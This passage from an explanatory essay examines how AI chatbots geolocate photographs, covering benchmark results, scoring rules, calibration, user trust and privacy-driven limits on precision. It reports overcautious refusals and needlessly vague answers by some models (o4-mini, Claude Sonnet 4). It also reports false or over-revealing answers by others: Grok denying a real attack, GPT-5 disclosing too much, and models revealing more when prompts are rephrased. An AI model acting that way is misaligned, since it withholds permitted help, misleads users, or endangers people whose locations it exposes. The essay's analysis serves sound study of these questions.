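Six pictures are too few to establish an error rate, and because Alexander reports no run without the special prompt, his trial can't show whether the prompt helped. He also mentions a contest in which o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, though some other people who tried the same pictures outscored o3.

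GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* (2025) describes larger tests that Bellingcat ran that summer. In June, its researchers ran 500 trials with 25 of their own holiday photographs, taken on every continent. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, and Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the chatbots. In August, they repeated the test on 24 models, leaving out five photographs they had since published. This time Google's AI Mode, a search service built on Gemini, came first.

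GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. o4-mini-high had identified a city street with skyscrapers, but GPT-5 in Thinking mode named the wrong country. For the photograph of Noordwijk with the Ferris wheel, most older models had at least named the Netherlands, but GPT-5's Thinking and Pro modes chose a beach in France. Only AI Mode named the right town. A newer model is not always better at guessing locations, and a user who had learned to trust ChatGPT's locations in June would have had to reassess that trust in August.

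Bellingcat graded the answers from 0 to 10, where 0 meant that the model did not try to identify the location. An abstention can therefore never score higher than a wild guess, whatever the photograph contains.

### What the GeoGuessr score rewards

GeoGuessr doesn't publish its scoring rule. Haas and colleagues recorded results from the game and worked out an approximate formula for the world map:

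score = 5000 × exp(−d/1492.7)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the pin and the true location. Researchers still use the formula as a standard measure, as in *X Marks the Spot* (2026), a paper on a newer type of geolocation model. A pin 200 km away earns about 4,370 points, and one 2,000 km away earns about 1,310. The score halves with every additional 1,035 km and never reaches zero. Alexander's guess of Spain, some 10,000 km from Argentina, would earn about six points.

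Suppose a player thinks there is a 60% chance that a scene is in place A and a 40% chance that it is in place B, 1,000 km away. A pin 1,000 km off earns about 2,560 points, and a pin 500 km off earns about 3,580.

| Pin | Points if A is right | Points if B is right | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 5,000 | 2,560 | 4,020 |
| On B | 2,560 | 5,000 | 3,540 |
| Halfway between | 3,580 | 3,580 | 3,580 |

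Placing the pin on A scores over 400 points more on average than placing it at the midpoint. The score falls fastest close to the true location, so moving the pin from A to the midpoint loses about 1,420 points if A is right and gains only about 1,020 if B is right. Even if A and B were equally likely, a pin on either would average about 3,780 points, still more than a pin at the midpoint.

With three candidates, a compromise can score higher than choosing one. If all three are equally likely and each is 1,000 km from the others, a pin in the middle of the triangle earns about 3,400 points, while a pin on one of them earns about 3,370 on average. The best pin is then somewhere the player knows is wrong. That makes sense for collecting points, but it would be a strange answer to "where is this?".

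The score does not depend on how sure the player is. A player who gives A a probability of 51% and one who gives it 99% should place the same pin, and both receive 5,000 points if A is right. A chatbot could add "I am certain" to every answer without losing a point, so a high score is evidence of skill at locating photographs but not of calibration.

Abstaining loses a lot of points. Mao and colleagues explained the scoring to the models and allowed them to answer "I do not know", which earns nothing. Any pin earns something, so guessing always scores higher than abstaining. On 80 locations outside the championship rounds, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the locations it answered, which implies that it answered only 23 of them. If it had placed a pin 2,000 km off for each of the other 57, its average would have risen to about 2,180.

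The related model GPT-5.4 answered for all 80 scenes and averaged 4,221. Most of the scenes therefore contained enough evidence for a good guess, and GPT-5.2 probably withheld many useful answers. This is some of the best evidence for committing to a guess, because it shows what users lose when a model doesn't answer. However, the researchers picked these Street View scenes by hand for a location game, and a close-up of a lawn might justify more caution.

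### The tests of 2026

In October 2026 Bellingcat gave models a harder test. It asked for a single set of coordinates for each of 52 photographs that nobody had published online, so the models couldn't have seen them in training or found copies by searching. Postma and Ramalho report that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed over half of the photographs within 25 km. Several models placed at least ten of the 52, or 19%, within 1 km, but none was close to perfect at finding the exact spot.

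Investigators often need the exact spot, but the GeoGuessr score barely distinguishes between small errors. A pin 500 m away earns only about 15 points more than one 5 km away. Bellingcat therefore added a logarithmic score, on which cutting the error from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

A few answers in the test contained no coordinates. The fast version of GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, labeled four photographs unsuitable for geolocation, and Mistral Large 4 once returned a message that the image held too little information. These look like abstentions, unlike the refusals some chatbots give on privacy grounds.

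Bellingcat was responding to a claim by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* stated that the best language models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The company had tested its own models and some others on 6,000 Flickr photos, without letting them use search or other tools. It compared their results with human results that Haas and colleagues had collected from 458 GeoGuessr matches.

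| Model or group of players | Median error | Share within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | |
| Master Division | 174 km | |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Gold Division | 1,714 km | |

The people and the models saw different pictures, so the table doesn't show that Mythos would beat a champion on the same photograph. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that the players had an advantage because they could look around and move. But the players' rounds got harder as a match went on. Haas and colleagues' model made larger errors in those matches than on a fixed set of Street View scenes, so the human figures are probably worse than they would be on an ordinary set. Flickr users also tend to photograph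 places worth photographing, while Street View includes many ordinary roads.

Anthropic had also removed images it considered impossible to locate, such as extreme close-ups. That is reasonable for measuring skill, but it excludes many of the pictures for which a best guess is hardest to defend. The company repeated the experiment on photographs from after the models' training data ended and found a similar distribution of results, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the main finding.

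One of Anthropic's examples concerns a pub in Cape Town called the "Stags Head". Mythos 5 combined the name with other clues and located the pub correctly. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 fixed on a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 went back and forth before answering Melbourne, Australia. All three models committed to an answer, but only Mythos 5 had weighed the name properly.

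澎湃新闻 checked Anthropic's claim using the ten photographs from ten countries mentioned earlier, which came from its staff's phones. It tested free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, along with GeoSeer and the open-source tool Geo-Sleuth. ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and Geo-Sleuth 0.63 km, far below the Champion Division's 151 km. Gemini's median was 259 km and DeepSeek's 420 km.

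Yet GeoSeer and Doubao had the highest total scores. The median does not reflect how bad the worst answers are, and ChatGPT and Geo-Sleuth each missed by more than 25 km on three photographs. One miss of 10,000 km loses 4,994 points, while missing by 25 km on all ten photographs loses only about 830 in total. GeoSeer and Doubao were less exact but more consistent. Which tool is better depends on whether the user minds an occasional enormous error. The fact-checkers warn that the order could easily change, since they tested only ten photographs in a single run.

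### A good average and a single photograph

The main objection to relying on these results is that they are averages, and a user usually has one photograph. Average accuracy is a good reason to ask the model, but the user can't use it to work out which answer to distrust. Half of Mythos Preview's answers were more than 37 km off, and coordinates look equally exact whether they are right or wrong.

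How hard a photograph looks to locate is also an unreliable guide to how accurately chatbots will place it. Before its test, 澎湃新闻 had fact-checkers rate the difficulty of locating each picture from 1 to 10. All six tools placed a Spanish scene rated 5 to within 1 km, missing by about 140 m on average. The Los Angeles street had the easiest rating but ranked seventh out of ten in total points, mainly because Gemini answered Japan.

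Defenders of the best guess can reply that users can ask the chatbot for its reasons. In Willison's trial, o3 listed a Californian number plate, poppies, an olive tree, pastel cottages and low green hills. A careful user can see that these clues support the central California coast but that none singles out Cambria. The user can then keep the region, treat the town as a suggestion and look at photographs of both Cambria and El Granada.

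A chatbot's reasons for its guess can also give the user something to look up. For a seaside photograph from Chile, ChatGPT cited a 2023 government decree that mentions a pier, a promenade and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. Many harbour towns have a pier and a promenade, so the decree is weak evidence that the photograph was taken there, but the user can look up the bay and compare it with the photograph.

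This reply assumes that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers at Georgia Tech have enlisted some of the world's top geolocators to compare models' reasons with those of the experts. The reply also assumes that the user can judge the reasons. For the Chilean photograph, Gemini cited a lens-shaped cloud, a classic sign of moist wind crossing mountains near a coast. The meteorology is sound, but few users would know how many other coasts have such clouds.

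## The case for stating uncertainty

To judge a chatbot's reasons, a user has to know how common the clues are in other places, and most users don't. The chatbot may know more about this, so it could weigh the clues itself and state how confident it is. On this view, its stated confidence should match the strength of the evidence. If it answers "My best guess is Portugal, at about 40%", it still commits to a best guess but also tells the user how likely that guess is to be wrong.

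### Four answers to one photograph

Take again the sunny street with the red cast-iron postbox and no legible text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole scene supports a 40% probability for Portugal, 25% for the United Kingdom, 20% for Malta and 15% for everywhere else, with Lisbon accounting for half of Portugal's share. A chatbot could answer in four ways.

| Answer | Chance of being right | What the user can do with it |
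|---|---|---|
| "This is Lisbon." | 20% | Compare the picture with streets in Lisbon |
| "Portugal 40%, United Kingdom 25%, Malta 20%, elsewhere 15%." | 40% for the first country, 85% for the three together | Check the countries in order, and decide whether 40% is enough to act on |
| "This is in Portugal." | 40% | Search one country |
| "I cannot tell." | No place named | Ask someone else or start from nothing |

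The answer "This is Lisbon" gives the user something definite to check. But if no street in Lisbon matches, the user doesn't know whether to try Porto or Malta next. A user who doesn't check will be wrong four times in five.

Dropping the city makes the answer right twice as often, but "This is in Portugal" is still wrong 60% of the time and includes no warning that it might be wrong. A less specific answer can replace a statement of uncertainty only when the evidence firmly supports it. For example, a British royal cipher under green paint firmly supports "Ireland". For the sunny street, the most specific answer with firm support is "Europe", which is too broad for most purposes.

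Answering "I cannot tell" avoids creating a false belief, but it leaves out the fact that three countries share 85% of the probability. The list includes that information and lets people with different stakes make different decisions. Suppose a newspaper considers one wrong caption as bad as 19 correct captions are good. It should print a location only if the probability is above 95%, because at 95% the expected gains and losses cancel out. Someone sorting old holiday pictures loses little from an error and can write "Portugal?" on the back of one at 40%. If the chatbot just answers "Portugal", neither of them can tell whether the probability is above their threshold.

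### Grading a stated probability

The GeoGuessr score can't reward a chatbot for admitting doubt, because it depends only on where the pin lands. A scoring rule grades the stated probability instead. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier, a statistician at the United States Weather Bureau, proposed in 1950. For a single claim such as "this is Portugal", it is

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

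The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the true chance that the location is Portugal is 40%, the expected penalty for claiming Portugal is 0.4 times the penalty when the claim is true plus 0.6 times the penalty when it is false.

| Stated probability of Portugal | Penalty if it is Portugal | Penalty if it is not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
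| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Claiming certainty costs two and a half times as much on average as reporting 40%. No other number does better than 40%, as a little algebra shows. If q is the true chance and p the stated probability, then

expected penalty = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term depends only on the evidence, so no choice of words can lower it. For the postbox it is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The second term is the penalty for misreporting the evidence, and it is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if reporting the true probability always gives a better expected score than any other report.

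Some scoring rules that look reasonable aren't proper. One example is a penalty equal to the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring. If the true chance that the photograph is from Portugal is 40%, reporting 40% gives an average penalty of 0.48, while reporting 0% gives only 0.40. A chatbot trained on that rule would learn to report 0% in this case, and 100% whenever the true chance was above 50%.

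Critics of hedging often complain that a chatbot that adds "I may be wrong" to everything is useless, and they are right about that chatbot. The phrase accompanies right and wrong answers equally often, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't help the user tell them apart. A chatbot that states the confidence its evidence warrants would not do this. The Brier score also discourages it, because it penalizes needless doubt as well as false certainty. If a legible street sign makes one country 95% likely and the chatbot states only 60% confidence, its expected penalty rises from about 0.05 to 0.17.

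For the five invented answers used earlier to illustrate calibration, the stated confidences of 90% and 60% give an average Brier penalty of 0.43. Giving all five answers 40%, which brought the calibration error to zero, lowers the penalty to 0.24. The penalty would fall further, to 0.15, if the model kept 90% for the Paris sign and 60% for the road sign in Spanish, but gave 50% to the Cyrillic shopfront and 40% to the pillar box and the rice terraces. Users need a model to be more confident about its better-supported answers, and doing so lowers its penalty.

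### When a list of candidates is informative

A list of possible locations can look careful and still mislead the user. If a chatbot names every country that has red postboxes, the list will usually include the right one, but the user learns little. Ranking the countries by likelihood helps, but even a correct ranking is not enough.

For a list of candidates, the Brier score is the sum of the candidates' squared errors, so the penalty ranges from 0 to 2. Here are the expected penalties for the sunny street, with "elsewhere" as a fourth candidate.

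| Portugal | United Kingdom | Malta | Elsewhere | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 0.715 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.750 |
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0.985 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.200 |

The list that starts with 85% ranks the countries correctly but scores worse than a list that gives all four candidates equal probability. If the street is in the United Kingdom, for example, the first list's penalty is about 1.54, mostly because it gives 85% to Portugal and only 10% to the United Kingdom. A user who acts on anything above 80% would rely on the first list and be wrong six times in ten, but would not rely on the equal list.

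Percentages are useful only if they are calibrated, and those that chatbots state often are not. A poorly calibrated list of possible locations is arguably more harmful than a flat assertion, because the alternatives suggest that the chatbot has weighed them. In Scott Alexander's trial, o3 placed a Michigan house in Minnesota with 40% confidence. It received a penalty of 0.16, compared with 1 if it had claimed certainty, but one photograph can't show whether 40% was the right number.

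### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Two leading developers have published rules that apply to such answers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have, treats calibration as part of honesty and says Claude "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". The words "or less" rule out automatic hedging. Anthropic also objects to "wishy-washy" responses when caution isn't needed, and describes giving "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers" to avoid controversy or placate people as epistemic cowardice. In the sunny street example, an unqualified "Lisbon" would break these rules, and so would "it could be anywhere" from a model that thinks Portugal is the most likely country.

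OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". The February 2025 version contained a rule titled "Express uncertainty", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule was a guideline, the lowest of the five levels of authority described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, below user instructions. A user who demands a single exact address could therefore override such a rule without meaning to.

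A medical example in the October 2025 version resembles the postbox problem. A user feels dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. OpenAI (2025) counts the flat reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. The approved reply first notes that dizziness has many possible causes, then gives orthostatic hypotension, a drop in blood pressure, as the typical explanation. The example belongs to a rule about medical, legal and financial advice, so OpenAI may not intend the same standard for photographs.

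In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification could matter for location questions, which can contain false premises. For example, someone might ask which street in Tel Aviv appears in a video of the Glasgow fire.

OpenAI has also tried to reduce hedging. When it updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it announced fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". These changes are compatible if the model drops caveats only from well-supported answers and sounds less certain in weakly supported ones.

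A developer's published rules are weak evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI calls its Model Spec partly a target and does not claim that its models follow it perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against such rules and found gaps of up to 20%. Its main analysis used each developer's own models as judges.

### How readers respond to confident and hedged answers

A chatbot's stated uncertainty is useful only if people react to it sensibly. The experiments on how people react used medical, academic and trivia questions rather than photographs, so their results apply to location answers only by analogy.

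*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the gap between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence. The researchers showed 301 people 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They could see the model's explanation, but not the internal probability it had assigned to its answer.

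In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how often readers were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Readers scored about 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of this information did not reach readers.

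Readers also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Accuracy was therefore only 50% to 55%, and readers used to easier questions would have expected more. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

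In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", in explanations of three lengths. For all three models, the 179 readers were most confident in the "sure" answers, less confident in the "somewhat sure" ones and least confident in the "not sure" ones. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them recognise right answers. If the same holds for photographs, a chatbot that lists fishing shacks, moored boats and a sheltered cove will seem more trustworthy than one that only names the harbour, whether or not those clues distinguish that harbour from its neighbours.

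The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing ratings, so no group of readers used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. Still, it is fairly direct evidence that wording can convey a model's internal confidence in a way that helps readers judge its reliability.

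The matched wording did not make the readers' own answers more accurate. This follows from the task. A reader who knows nothing about physics and hears "I am not sure, but A" should usually still choose A, because no other option has better support. Knowing that A is doubtful helps only if the reader can do something besides choosing, such as looking for more evidence or declining to print the claim. People with a photograph often have those options, and they can also use a ranked list to decide which country to try next.

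### Do users ignore numbers?

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested numerical statements of uncertainty. In the study, 192 people received eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links and search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it in different forms.

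| What participants saw | Agreed with the chatbot | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One percentage for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A percentage for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

The single percentage lowered people's confidence in their own answers, so they hadn't ignored it completely, but it had no significant effect on agreement or accuracy. This result is some of the best support for the objection that numbers don't work.

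However, the quality of the percentages weakens that conclusion. The researchers asked the model for each percentage and didn't select answers for which that percentage was accurate. They suggest that overconfident estimates may be one reason accuracy didn't improve. Readers lose nothing by ignoring a percentage that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a calibrated one.

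The percentage may also have influenced which answers people checked. Participants who saw it reported searching the web for about 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. The group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference. This comparison is suggestive at most, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't prove that the groups differed.

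Showing uncertainty in more detail had drawbacks. Shading individual words increased agreement with the chatbot, and giving a percentage for each reasoning step discouraged checking. On a typical question, 32% of people shown these percentages opened a link, compared with 56% of the group without them. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display let people assess the answer without outside sources. A chatbot that gave separate percentages for the postbox, the paving and the sunlight might likewise make users feel that its answer had already been checked.

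The wording of a warning also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

Users who rely less on chatbots may also discard correct answers, so lower reliance is not an improvement in itself. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which several interventions reduced over-reliance on chatbots but did not make reliance more appropriate. It also cites work in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. The finding about inconsistencies supports giving users a ranked list of possible locations. When users asked Grok about the wrecked school in Minab, it answered Peshawar,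 Kabul or Minab depending on when and how they asked. A single reply listing all three would have shown each user the conflict.

Citing sources helps less reliably. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that people tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, and rarely check them systematically. Their trust usually falls once they do check. For example, Grok's link to an NBC broadcast about Peshawar looked like proof until a user opened it and saw different footage.

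It is harder to establish how people respond outside experiments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real conversations show what users type next, but mostly don't show what they believe or later decide. For example, a user who reads "about 40%" and checks a map without saying so leaves the same record as one who ignores the number.

### "Likely" and "about 40%"

Words such as "likely" have a different weakness, which is that they are imprecise. One reader may take "likely Portugal" to mean 55% and another 90%, and a newspaper that requires 95% confidence can't tell how far short the answer falls. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such phrases a simple and effective way to communicate uncertainty. Their results support both points, since readers ranked "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" correctly, which is enough to decide which of two answers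 to check first but not to assign either a probability.

Putting a number beside a word like "likely" removes most of the ambiguity, as in "Portugal is the most likely country, at about 40%". The number might suggest more precision than the chatbot has, since nobody can justify 37% rather than 40% from a postbox. Rounding fixes this and barely worsens the expected score. For solecito_92, where the invented figures gave Mexico 37%, reporting 40% would add 0.0009 to the expected Brier penalty, while reporting 90% would add 0.28.

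## The case for declining to answer

A calibrated answer can still do harm. A stranger might upload a picture of a private house and ask for the address because he wants to confront the person who lives there. "Probably Elm Road, about 80%" would be honest but would still help him find the house. One argument for declining is that a chatbot shouldn't answer such a request, however good its evidence is. A separate argument is that the chatbot often lacks the evidence to identify the location.

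### Two reasons for silence

A chatbot has reason to abstain from naming a location when the evidence is weak, and to refuse when answering would break a rule that protects somebody. Either reason can apply without the other.

| Picture and request | Does the evidence support an answer? | Could an answer harm someone? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas, from a curious user | Yes | Hardly | Name the place |
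| Close-up of a lawn, from its owner | No | No | Abstain |
| House with a legible street name, from a stranger looking for the resident | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| House with no readable text, from the same stranger | No | Yes | Refuse, even if a guess is possible |

Better evidence gives a chatbot less reason to abstain because it is unsure, but more reason to refuse because the answer could do harm. If a sharper copy of a house photo makes the street name legible, the chatbot no longer has a reason to abstain, but its answer is more dangerous. Improvements in the models have the same effect. When a chatbot could place a photo only to within a few hundred kilometres, it had little reason to refuse.

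The wording of a reply often doesn't show which reason applies. In tests by Grainge and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give a usable location 61.4% of the time, largely because it replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The failure rate was 33.1% for o3 and zero for GPT-4.1. All three models saw the same pictures, and the prompt asked only for a speculative guess, so o4-mini was probably refusing rather than lacking evidence. Idefics, an open-source model, failed even more often, at 75.5%, but mainly because it didn't produce numerical coordinates, so a high failure rate doesn't necessarily indicate caution.

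In the same tests, o4-mini's reported accuracy at naming the right country was 72%. The calculation seems to have left out most of the model's failures, because the figure could not have been much above 39% if every failure had counted as a wrong answer.

A vague refusal can mislead the user about the picture. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a family photograph before posting it may take "I can't help with that" to mean that the picture doesn't reveal where it was taken. Claiming ignorance, as in "there isn't enough detail to tell", is worse when the street name is legible, because the claim is false. A chatbot can avoid both problems by saying "I won't help locate a private home".

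### What a photograph can give away

People who post a picture have agreed to show what is in it, but they may not have thought about what a model can infer from it. The usual precaution is to remove the hidden location data from the file, but this leaves visible clues such as road markings and shop signs.

*Mission: Impossible* (2025) studies an attacker who has only the picture, with no embedded coordinates, timestamp or user profile. In one example, a human rights activist attends a confidential meeting in a remote area, and an opponent could work out where it took place from a photograph somebody posts. To estimate how far such inference could go, Liu, Deng and colleagues built Ethan, a system that combines a fine-tuned model with step-by-step reasoning. They trained it on 30,000 items and tested it on 20,000 others.

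| Distance from the true location | Share of Ethan's answers within it |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 28.7% |
| 25 km | 59.2% |
| 200 km | 91.4% |
| 750 km | 95.6% |

Ethan was a purpose-built system, and Liu and colleagues stress that the ordinary models of the time had low accuracy in absolute terms. An answer accurate to within 1 km still leaves an area of about 3.1 square kilometres to search, which in a city can contain thousands of homes. In the remote area where the meeting takes place, it may contain only one building.

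GPT-4.1 did far better on pictures resembling social-media posts than on street views. Grainge and colleagues argue from this result that current models are best at locating people's surroundings and weaker on the scenes that matter for disaster response or urban planning. They also warn that companies could use inferred locations as a new source of personal data for advertising.

The contrast may be due more to text than to people, since most of the social-media-like pictures contained text. A restaurant with its name over the door is easy to locate, and locating it usually harms nobody. A high score on such pictures therefore doesn't show how often a model could find a home from a picture taken in the garden.

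*Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report by the campaigning organisation Privacy International, lists identification, tracking, data leakage, gendered threats and commercial misuse among the risks of chatbots inferring locations from photographs. Average accuracy is a poor measure of several of these risks, because the harm falls on a few people. If a woman is hiding from a former partner, one correct answer is enough to put her in danger, even if the chatbot fails on most other photographs.

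A chatbot usually can't determine who is asking, or why. A refusal rule must therefore rely largely on the picture and the wording of the request, and it will stop some harmless users along with the dangerous ones. It is unclear how many users are dangerous. Studies by Liu and colleagues and by Grainge and colleagues measured what models can do, not how often people use them to find someone.

### When the address is wrong

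Errors don't make a request for somebody's address safe. If the stranger with the picture of the house receives the wrong address and goes there, he confronts a household that has nothing to do with his quarrel. For a visitor who acts on whatever he is told,

expected harm = p × harm to the person sought + (1 − p) × harm to a stranger

where p is the chance that the address is right. If an angry visit is equally bad for whoever receives it, the total is the same at 20% as at 90%. Accuracy only changes who is likely to suffer. Stating the uncertainty reduces the harm if it persuades the visitor to stay at home, but a ranked list of three addresses could also lead him to try all three.

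There is no known documented case of a chatbot's location error bringing hostility to an uninvolved household. The recorded errors mostly concern news pictures, and they misled people about events, as when Grok told users that a real attack on an Iranian school hadn't happened. Cases involving private homes would be hard to trace, because the household would rarely learn why the visitor had come. This harm is a reasonable inference from how people use addresses, but its frequency is so far unknown.

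### What OpenAI's rules say

OpenAI has treated privacy and uncertainty separately since it first published its rules for model behaviour in 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Protect people's privacy" as a rule and "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour, which must be consistent with the rules. Under that ordering, admitting that a private address might be wrong would not justify giving it out.

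OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a general commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* more specifically explains that the company trains its models to decline requests for certain private or sensitive information, including data about individuals, even if it is publicly available. Covering public information matters for location because revealing a home address can cause harm even if the address appears in a directory.

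The word "certain" is vague, however. None of these statements mentions photographs or specifies whether a street scene with a recognisable passer-by counts as private information. The models' behaviour is a better guide to how OpenAI has applied its rules, and the most detailed evidence of that behaviour comes from research into how precise an answer should be.

### Setting how precise an answer may be

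An answer can reveal a country, a city or a building, so a rule can limit how precise answers are instead of forbidding them altogether. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, 2024) tested whether a second model could monitor conversations about a picture's location and detect when they had revealed too much. General-purpose models with suitable instructions did this about as well as specially trained ones when the limit was a country or city. For finer limits, such as the name of a restaurant or building, training on labelled examples appeared to be necessary.

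In that design, an administrator sets the same limit for all pictures. This could suit a company with a clear privacy policy, but a public chatbot receives pictures of both landmarks and back gardens. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the limit depend on the picture. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from.

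Yang and colleagues selected 1,200 pictures with sensitive features, such as bystanders, children or protests, from more than 100,000. Annotators answered seven questions about each one, including whether the photographer meant to show the location and whether a face was visible. In the last question, they decided whether a model should give the exact location, only the country or city, or nothing as specific as a country. The researchers call the last option abstention, although their reason for it is privacy. They then asked the models where each photograph was taken and compared the precision of the answers with the annotators' limits.

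| Model | Too precise | Too vague | Matched the annotators | Within 25 km of the true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 45.3% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0% | 9.6% | 46.3% | 37.4% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 49.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 48.5% | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% | 12.9% |

All five models matched the annotators on about half of the pictures. When GPT-5 was wrong, it usually revealed too much, while Claude Sonnet 4 usually revealed too little. Most models revealed more when the researchers changed how they asked, so these figures probably understate what a persistent user could learn.

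GPT-4.1-mini was too precise less often than the larger GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because smaller models are less confident about where a picture was taken and so abstain more. If so, GPT-4.1-mini's better privacy record partly reflects a weaker ability to identify locations, and a more capable successor could lose that advantage under the same rules. The test can't separate low confidence from caution about privacy because it counts abstentions and refusals together.

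The annotators' limits are open to dispute. Two annotators agreed well on a sample of 200 pictures, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were following detailed guidelines written by the researchers, so the score shows that people can apply those guidelines consistently, not that the public agrees with them. Private spaces, indoors and outdoors, made up only 2.5% of all the pictures, or about 30, so the results are better evidence about people in public places than about homes.

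Some of the models could choose a suitable level but didn't apply it when answering. GPT-5 picked the annotators' level for 64.7% of the pictures when given the three options and a summary of the guidelines. Showing it three similar pictures with approved answers cut its rate of over-precise answers by 24.9%, but someone has to find and label those examples first.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, looked for the missing information inside four small models. They recorded the numbers in one layer of each network just before it produced the first word of its answer, and fitted a simple formula to predict the annotators' level from them. The formula matched the annotators' level for 54% to 59% of the pictures, while the models' answers matched it for 28% to 47%. This shows that the networks contained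 relevant information that their answers didn't reflect, though it doesn't mean that the models understood privacy, since the researchers used labelled pictures to fit the formula.

Chen and colleagues then used the prediction to adjust those internal numbers while the model was answering, to make it give less detail for some pictures and more for others. For Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model, agreement with the annotators rose from 47.3% to 58.5%. For the most sensitive pictures, where the annotators wanted no location at all, the model still gave one 54.2% of the time, down from 82.7%.

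A written privacy policy worked less well. When Chen and colleagues added one to the instructions of a Llama model from Meta, over-precise answers fell from 40.7% to 23.9%, but answers that were too vague rose from 20.6% to 40.7%, and overall agreement dropped slightly. The policy made the model reveal less in general, including where there was little to protect.

### The cost of silence

Claude Sonnet 4's low rate of over-precise answers came with a large loss of accuracy. It placed 12.9% of the pictures within 25 km, against 43.2% for GPT-5. Some of that loss was deliberate and welcome, but the annotators considered its answers too vague in 39.2% of cases. Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Las Vegas replica of the Eiffel Tower. Withholding the exact location because a person is prominent in the picture protects very little, since anyone can recognise the tower.

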